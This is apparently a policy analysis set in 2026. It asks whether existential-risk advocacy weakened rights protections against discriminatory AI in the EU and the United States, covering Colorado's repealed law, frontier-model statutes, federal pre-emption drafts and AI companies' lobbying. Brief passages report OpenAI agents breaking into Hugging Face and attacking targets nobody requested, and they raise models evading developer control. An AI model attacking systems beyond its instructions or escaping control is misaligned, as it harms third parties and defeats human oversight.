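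They also made the practical argument that the standards and guidelines meant to help companies comply were late. The Act requires, for instance, that training data be relevant and sufficiently representative, and a company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they didn't. The Commission then missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Companies could legally have complied without the standards, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept, which would have been harder for a small software firm than for Google.

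Opponents considered the practical argument a pretext. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the Omnibus was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies and that the Commission had adopted the companies' main messages. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reported their analysis, they called the plans an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights.

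### A rejected applicant under the two timetables

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's job application in November 2026 after a CV-screening tool ranks her near the bottom. The tool went on sale that September and runs on a frontier model released earlier that year.

Under the old timetable, the maker's duties on data quality, risk management and record-keeping would already have applied. The bank would have had to tell her that it was using a high-risk system to help decide on her application. She could then have demanded an explanation or complained to the market surveillance authority.

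Under the new timetable, neither the maker nor the bank has these duties until December 2027. She may never learn that a program ranked her, and she can't complain about a breach of duties that don't yet apply. Her right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, which the Omnibus did not expressly postpone. But that right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so the bank could argue that she can't use it until the rules on those systems apply.

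She still has her older rights. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions and lets her ask the bank for the personal data it holds on her, which may include her score. Under EU equality law, if she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that it treated her fairly. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired somebody else, although a court may count a complete refusal to give information against the employer. The AI Act's records and explanations would have helped her get such facts. A proposed directive on AI liability would also have helped, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

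The model's developer, meanwhile, has had to meet all its duties since releasing the model, including providing documentation to the tool's maker. If it signed the Code, it also had to assess whether the model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control, and consider whether discrimination was a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines, but neither these powers nor the developer's duties give the applicant anything to use against the bank.

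The delay could also have effects after December 2027. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Postponing the start therefore extends the exemption to hiring tools that reach the market during the extra sixteen months. The tool in this example would have been covered under the old timetable, but its maker may now be exempt from the Act's duties for makers as long as the design stays much the same.

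### What caused the delay

The Omnibus meets the first condition of the test more clearly, because it delayed rights that the legislature had already adopted and reduced the number of systems they will cover. It does not meet the other conditions. The leaders who called for a pause cited growth, costs and competition with America and China. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had every reason to identify those responsible, blamed technology companies. The package also reopened the GDPR, the rules on electronic privacy and the Data Act, and fear of extinction can hardly explain the changes the Commission wanted to make to the rules on cookies.

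Late standards, the competitiveness agenda and industry pressure are together enough to explain the delay without existential-risk advocacy. Late standards gave the Commission a defensible reason for some delay to the high-risk rules, but they can't explain the changes to the GDPR. The competitiveness agenda, which governments as well as companies supported, explains the whole package. Industry pressure added urgency, though companies did not get the pause they had also requested in the rules for general-purpose models.

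Timing is a simpler explanation for the different treatment of models and hiring tools than a victory for existential-risk advocates. The duties on models had already started when the Commission made its proposal, and model providers had a finished Code to follow, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. Suspending rules already in force would also have been harder to justify as giving companies time to prepare.

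Work on frontier models could still have delayed rights-based regulation indirectly. The AI Office supervised the Code while also working on the rest of the Act, and officials may have put off the guidelines on high-risk systems to finish the Code. In July 2025, the Code's safety chairs were urging the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, out of 200 for the Act as a whole. Staffing records could show whether work on the Code delayed the guidelines. It would explain the late guidelines at most, since CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the standards.

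## Did existential-risk concerns weaken rights protections in the United States?

Existential-risk concerns played no visible part in the clearest loss of rights protection in the United States, but they could contribute to a future one. In May 2026, under pressure from business, the governor and the Trump administration, Colorado repealed the country's first broad law against discrimination by AI before it took effect. In June, two members of Congress proposed audits and risk plans for developers of frontier models in return for a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Congress had not passed the proposal by early December.

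### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance or health care. Developers and the companies that used their systems ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The bill's definition of that term included unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so it covered a seemingly neutral program that put one group at a disadvantage, as in the *Griggs* case.

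Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the law gave companies a practical way to meet it. If a deployer ran a risk-management programme, assessed the impact of its systems and met the law's other requirements, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Deployers had to repeat the impact assessment every year and within 90 days of modifying a system, according to HR Dive. If a developer discovered that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

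The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Instead, it gives individuals rights to information and review from 1 January 2027.

The new law is wider in some ways. It covers software simpler than AI, and it applies whenever the software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. The law firm Goodwin thinks this is probably a lower bar than the old law's "substantial factor" test (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law also removes an exemption for banks and credit unions.

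| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before anyone applies | Reasonable care, a risk-management programme, yearly impact assessments | None |
| Notice about the software | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Information after a rejection | The main reasons, and how far the system contributed | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role; more about the tool and the data on request |
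| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Review by a person | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

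### What a rejected applicant gains and loses

Suppose the bank in the earlier example is in Denver, and it rejects the woman in February 2027 after its CV-screening tool ranked her near the bottom. The 2024 law might not have helped her, because of its exemption for banks. Under the new law, the bank must describe the tool's role in its decision. If she asks, it must also name the tool and its developer and list the kinds and sources of personal data used.

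She can also ask for a person to reconsider her application. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, and look at the original evidence, such as her CV, rather than simply defer to the ranking. But a bank with 5,000 applicants for a few posts could argue that such reviews are not commercially reasonable.

Her main loss is that nobody has to check the tool for bias before she applies. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the tool puts through 300 of the men and 200 of the women. An impact assessment would compare the two groups, but she would have no way of seeing the difference herself, even if the bank's letter and her personal data were accurate.

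Goodwin argues that companies may keep testing for bias anyway. Applicants cannot sue for breaches of the new law, but they can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law, and courts must then divide the blame between the developer and the deployer. The new law also voids contracts that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Both therefore have some reason to test their tools, but only if they expect applicants to sue, and suing will be harder without the assessments that might have shown a pattern of discrimination.

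The state also cannot do much checking of its own. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need less than half an extra full-time post.

Some of the new law's content also depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. In October the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected that deployers could use provisions in the draft rules to avoid responsibility. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups also wanted changes because they thought the draft rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to comply.

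### Who wanted Colorado's law changed

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had "reservations" about the 2024 law when he signed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, partly to try again, but legislators only postponed the law from February to the end of June 2026. He also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and dozens of his colleagues opposed.

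The Trump administration added to the pressure in December 2025, when the president signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including one based on free speech. xAI said the law would force developers to stop pursuing objective truth and to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

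The Justice Department then moved to join the case, arguing that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between races and sexes while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees the move as consistent with the president's order (*DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

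The replacement followed within weeks. Legislators took it up on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Polis signed it two days later. The lawsuit probably hurried them, and the law firm Jenner & Block had predicted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it might lead to new amendments or another delay. But the lawsuit can't be the original cause, because legislators had tried to change the law a year earlier, and Goodwin traces the new text to a bipartisan committee's recommendations. Even the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace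 2024 law* (2026).

Some rights groups accepted the replacement law. At a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition supported the bill, as did the Colorado Technology Association, an industry group (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary for SB26-189*, 2026). Consumer Reports, union representatives, the research institute Data & Society and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. The committee approved the bill by five votes to none. By then a court had blocked the old law and the governor wanted to change it, so the ACLU may have supported the new law because a weaker law looked better than none, even if it preferred the old one.

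None of the speakers represented an existential-risk group, which means that these groups neither attacked the old law there nor defended it.

Colorado therefore meets only the first condition of the four-part test for crowding out, that a rights provision was weakened. There is no sign that existential-risk advocates or their framing played a part. Musk often warns about superintelligence, but his company's lawsuit relied on free speech and equal protection, not extinction risk. Legislators also did not give up the duty of care to save a rule on frontier models. Business opposition, a reluctant governor and a hostile federal government are enough to explain the repeal. Colorado passed the original law in May 2024, a year after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings leave legislators no time to address discrimination.

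### The laws on frontier models that survived

California and New York kept their frontier-model laws, which protect against catastrophe, while Colorado was retreating from its protections against discrimination. Critics could see this contrast as evidence that existential-risk concerns crowded out rights protections.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same, after amendments in 2026 |
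| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same, after amendments in 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | Largely the same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
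| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

These laws were also weaker than their supporters had wanted. SB 53 was a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder version before signing it that December.

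*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives an example of how little SB 53 can require. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, reports that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make it publish as much as its competitors do.

Illinois has gone further with a law that requires independent audits, though the law was not yet in force when Bullock wrote in July. Because AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete by causing as little trouble as possible. He thinks the state lacks the expertise and powers to prevent this.

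Cost and the number of opponents explain the contrast with Colorado better than competition between the two causes. SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of companies, most of which already published material similar to what it requires. Colorado's 2024 law would have applied to companies throughout the state that used software to choose employees, tenants or borrowers. The Justice Department's equal-protection argument against Colorado was specific to discrimination, so it would be of little use against a rule about reporting safety incidents.

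### The fight over pre-emption since 2025

Federal pre-emption threatens both kinds of state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Bullock describes it as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". EPIC counts 40 attorneys general, hundreds of legislators and hundreds of public-interest organisations among the opponents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that works on risks from advanced AI, also campaigned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

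*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders made another attempt at pre-emption that November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. Trump's executive order followed in December. A president cannot cancel state laws by order alone, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to do it.

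In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. The administration also kept using Colorado's law as its example of bad state legislation. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

These attempts targeted rules that the industry or the administration disliked, and concern about extinction had little to do with them. Americans for Responsible Innovation was defending the states' power to pass both rights laws and frontier-model laws, even if frontier models were its main concern. In 2025, at least, this part of the existential-risk camp was on the same side as civil-rights groups.

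### What the Great American AI Act offers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their draft federal AI bill on 4 June 2026. They released the 269-page text for comment before formally introducing the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under the trade described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

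The draft would require developers to publish their safety frameworks, describe each new model's abilities and limits, and report serious incidents. Private auditors would regularly judge whether the developers' precautions were adequate. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would happen twice a year and names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies affected. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, would get $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and set rules on their conflicts of interest.

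These powers are stronger than anything in SB 53, but Bullock points out a gap. The Center could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, yet it isn't clear that a developer would have to act on an auditor's criticisms. The draft would also protect whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, not a serious danger that was legal.

The draft takes some of these provisions almost word for word from SB 53, whose threshold for a catastrophic risk counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. Under such a standard, a hiring tool that unfairly rejected 100,000 women would not present a catastrophic risk.

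The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, objected that the draft left out civil rights. States would lose powers over both frontier safety and bias in the development of AI models, but Congress would supply a substitute only for frontier safety. Congress could have drawn on Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, which would ban discriminatory algorithms in important decisions and require independent audits for bias.

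### Which state laws would fall

The draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before release, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It would not override laws that apply to everyone, such as a general ban on discrimination in hiring, or laws on "post-deployment activities". Bullock finds the second exemption somewhat opaque.

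He expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just at how legislators phrased it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The Court reasoned that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law prevented states from doing.

Three hypothetical rules on hiring software show what this could mean:

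- A state makes employers tell applicants that a program ranked them. This regulates the use of the program, so it should survive.
- A state makes developers train hiring models to avoid unequal results for men and women. This regulates development, so the federal law would override it.
- A state bans the sale of any hiring model that its developer did not test for bias before release. This looks like a rule about sales, but a court could treat it like the ban on pork.

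Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" override Colorado's 2026 law and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. That may be too sweeping, because Colorado's duties to notify applicants and review rejections apply to the employer once the tool is in use, and so resemble the first rule. The developer's duty to describe its training data seems more likely to be overridden. Nobody can be sure, because no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to define what it overrides. The draft would be a more certain obstacle to new state laws requiring developers to prevent discrimination, as Colorado's 2024 law did.

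### How safety groups responded

Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the pre-emption, as did the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. One safety group also complained that the plan did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These groups had their own reasons to object, since the draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and prevent states from passing stronger laws until 2029 or later.

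Bullock shared much of this criticism and concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, but he wanted Congress to amend it. He argues that if AI soon becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to regulate it, and that it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. Eight days after the draft appeared, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its Fable 5 model to foreigners, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock saw this as an example of officials having to improvise because they lacked a proper legal framework.

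As a compromise, he recommends "one-to-one" pre-emption, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk would replace only state rules on catastrophic risk. This would leave Colorado's rights for job applicants in place. He believes an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support such a bill or stay neutral. This is only one commentator's estimate, but it suggests that many advocates do not think federal audits would justify losing state rights laws. It also suggests that they would accept a federal law with no civil-rights provisions, as long as it left the states free to write their own.

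### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

The draft had little support in either party's leadership. A House Democratic commission on AI said it did not meet "the enormity of the moment", and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. In July, House members of both parties introduced a narrower bill, drawn from the draft, that included audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

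By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills, and Bullis (2026) picked out five competing ones in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two Senate proposals that Bullock singles out as exceptions to Congress's usual timidity were still pending. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require federal testing of the most advanced systems before release. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting another bill with the majority leader.

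Coxon's resignation that month made legislators more willing to act, but not much quicker. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By early December none of these bills had become law. Any that Congress does not pass before new members take their seats in January will lapse.

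Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely, but they will still need the president's signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour light regulation. A narrow bill on frontier models might be less likely to be vetoed than a ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the administration has attacked by name. If so, the next Congress could pass a law on catastrophic risk and none on rights simply because of what Trump is willing to sign.

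### Would the federal draft crowd out rights?

The Great American AI Act does not yet meet the first condition of the test, because it is still a draft and cannot take away anyone's rights. If Congress enacted it unchanged, states would lose the power to require developers to prevent bias while building their models, and Colorado might lose part of its new law.

The second condition is largely met. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption. Trahan wrote that she decided to support the bill after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, and the draft borrows from SB 53, which existential-risk groups had sponsored. But she was worried about cyberattacks, which also worry many people who don't think about extinction. Existential-risk advocates contributed to the trade more through their ideas than through their lobbying, and at least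 two prominent safety groups opposed the override.

The draft meets the third condition more clearly than any other case in the United States or the European Union, because its two sponsors wrote the trade between federal rules on catastrophic risk and the states' powers into a single text. In the EU's Code of Practice, a trade between loss of control and discrimination is only an inference.

On the fourth condition, the industry and most Republican leaders wanted pre-emption regardless of catastrophic risk, but they had failed to get it twice in 2025, when they offered almost nothing in return. If the audits won enough Democratic votes to pass the override, they would be a partial cause of the loss. Trahan's support alone does not show that they could, since House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. No published evidence shows that she gave up a civil-rights provision to get the audits,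 though an earlier version of the text could settle whether she did.

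## Does existential-risk advocacy serve the AI companies?

Existential-risk advocacy serves some AI companies in some ways, but their conduct does not suggest that they invented or control it. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's first major bill on catastrophic risk from AI. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies called for slower development, although OpenAI's president had helped finance the main campaign against regulation. A month later safety groups turned against Anthropic, the company most closely associated with safety rules, over a federal bill it had drafted.

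### Three claims about the companies' interests

Critics who speak of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often conflate three claims that predict different behaviour.

One argument is that extinction talk is advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful and therefore worth buying or investing in. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department "called 'existential risk.'"

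Another claim is that safety rules give large companies a "moat" that keeps smaller rivals out. Suppose an outside audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A rule can exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does, but if the audit rule used SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a company that grew past it would suddenly have to spend 2% of its revenue. The moat claim has supporters on the right as well as the left. *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026), published in the conservative outlet Townhall, warned that regulation could cement the biggest companies' dominance.

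The last claim is that extinction talk steers regulators towards future models and away from liability for products already in use.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies warn when they want money or customers, and stop when warnings cost them something | Companies give up revenue because of the danger, or try to keep warnings quiet |
| Moat | Large companies support costly rules and small ones oppose them | Large companies fight rules that exempt small ones |
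| Steering | Companies accept duties on future models but resist liability for present products | Companies accept both or resist both |

### Who fought over SB 1047

Under SB 1047, developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its sponsors included Encode and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

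Most of the large companies did not support Wiener's bill. OpenAI told him that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier models rather than the states. Google warned that the bill would make California an unattractive place to develop AI. Meta, which lets anyone download many of its models, objected that a developer cannot control what other people do with a model after release. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator said that the bill would hurt small companies.

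Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred, and instead to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

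Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he feared that it would burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, and he argued that smaller, specialised models could be as disruptive as the large ones the bill covered. His second reason resembles the critics' case for regulating uses such as hiring, whatever the size of the model.

This record gives the moat claim little support. If the bill had protected OpenAI, Google and Meta from small rivals at a cost they could easily afford, they should have welcomed it. The start-ups' opposition fits the claim better, but the bill exempted nearly all of them. Many had a different reason to worry because they build on free models from companies like Meta. If legal risk made Meta stop releasing those models, start-ups would have to pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access to theirs. A rule can therefore help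 the companies that sell closed models without imposing any duty on small companies. But OpenAI and Google, two of the three most likely beneficiaries, opposed the bill.

The claim that extinction warnings are advertising for AI companies is also weak. OpenAI's leaders signed the extinction statement, then a year later fought a bill aimed at preventing catastrophes. That looks like hypocrisy, which critics had predicted, but it also shows that the advocates wanted something OpenAI did not. Swoboda and colleagues report that in the same summer, whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting officials to safety risks. A company that used danger to sell its product would have less reason to suppress such warnings, unless it only wanted to control who described the danger.

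### The call for a slowdown

The companies' public position changed on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

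Amodei proposed three steps, which did not include halting training. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

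Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours that the pace of AI development should slow, according to Isaac (2026) in the *New York Times* report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI had also just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

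The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list on the stock market, with talk of a $30 trillion potential market. The company was "not worried enough to delay going public". A limit on progress would suit whichever company was ahead when the limit began. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. That may well be right, but it also means he came to favour slowing down when his company had the most to gain from keeping the existing order.

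Altman, by contrast, gave something up when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". But Wimbish and Dayen suspect that heavy losses are behind the talk of a slowdown, and those losses would explain the delay as well as concern about safety would, so we can't infer his motive from it.

In *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, Dayen (2026) extends the financial argument and shows why "the industry" is too broad a term. Slower progress would let Anthropic and OpenAI spend less, but it would hurt the companies that sell them chips and data centres, and the investors who profit from the boom. President Trump sided with these suppliers and investors. He called reports of an AI apocalypse a hoax and made a surprise phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology summit.

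### Would a coordinated slowdown be a cartel?

Wimbish and Dayen call the plan "cartelization". They cite signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up an organisation to write and police their own standards.

If two companies each spent $20 billion a year on training and only one cut its budget to $12 billion, that company would lose its customers to the other's better model. If both made the cut, each would save $8 billion and keep its customers. Amodei presents this as an advantage, since coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But an agreement to end a dangerous race could have the same terms as an agreement to stop competing. The two would differ in what the companies did with the time and money, and in whether outsiders could check.

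Such agreements can violate American competition law even when the parties say they serve the public good. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers over an agreement not to compete on pollution controls, which had slowed the arrival of cleaner cars. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

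Amodei has a point when he writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company that slowed down alone might lose the lead to a less careful rival, but if it agreed with its rivals to slow down together, it might end up in court. But warning one another about an attack by rogue agents carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how capable next year's models may be. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

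Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. An exemption would be valuable to the companies, and Congress could achieve the same slowdown without it by setting the limits itself, since companies don't need permission to collude in order to obey a statute. A company that wanted to protect its lead would at least have to make its case publicly.

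The Prospect also argues that governments should use the laws they have. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says that the Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm from their products. This approach suits cases where a chatbot has hurt a child or a company has misled customers about safety. It is less suited to loss of control, because liability works mainly after the damage, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test, not a product on sale. It also depends on the Commission's willingness to act. A legislature can demand enforcement now and also write new rules for frontier models.

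### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Critics could now compare what the company said in public with the legal text it wanted.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend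 on the result. BagheeraAltered (2026) adds in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* that only a federal judge could halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

An evaluator might believe that a model has a one-in-five chance of escaping control within two years but not regard that risk as "imminent", in which case the 72-hour rule would not require a report. If the evaluator did report it, the government would still have to persuade a judge, and the developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

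Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft bill. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was among the critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had also written the Great American AI Act. Hashim thought the draft arguably made a dangerous release even harder to prevent, and feared that passing it would forestall stronger laws. He saw the draft as a victory for Anthropic's business interests.

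Anthropic answered that the draft contained sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. It conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.

In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. These principles go well beyond the October draft, so it would be unfair to judge the company by the draft alone. But principles place no burden on the company until someone drafts them as clauses, and the clauses that Anthropic had taken to Congress were mild.

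Whether a rule restrains anyone depends on its details, and the dispute over evaluators is an example. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because governments require them, and that an evaluator who earns a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. He expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Karpf exaggerates when he calls the plan self-regulation, because Amodei does want governments to make other companies accept evaluators. But he is right to ask who pays the evaluators, and Anthropic proposed the arrangement he feared in its draft.

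Anthropic's wish to extend its own practices to everyone also supports a narrower form of the moat claim. A company that already pays for evaluators loses little when the law requires them, while its rivals have to catch up. But those rivals are OpenAI, Google and xAI, not start-ups. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists export controls on chips among the measures Anthropic has supported, and those controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

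### Who pays to oppose regulation

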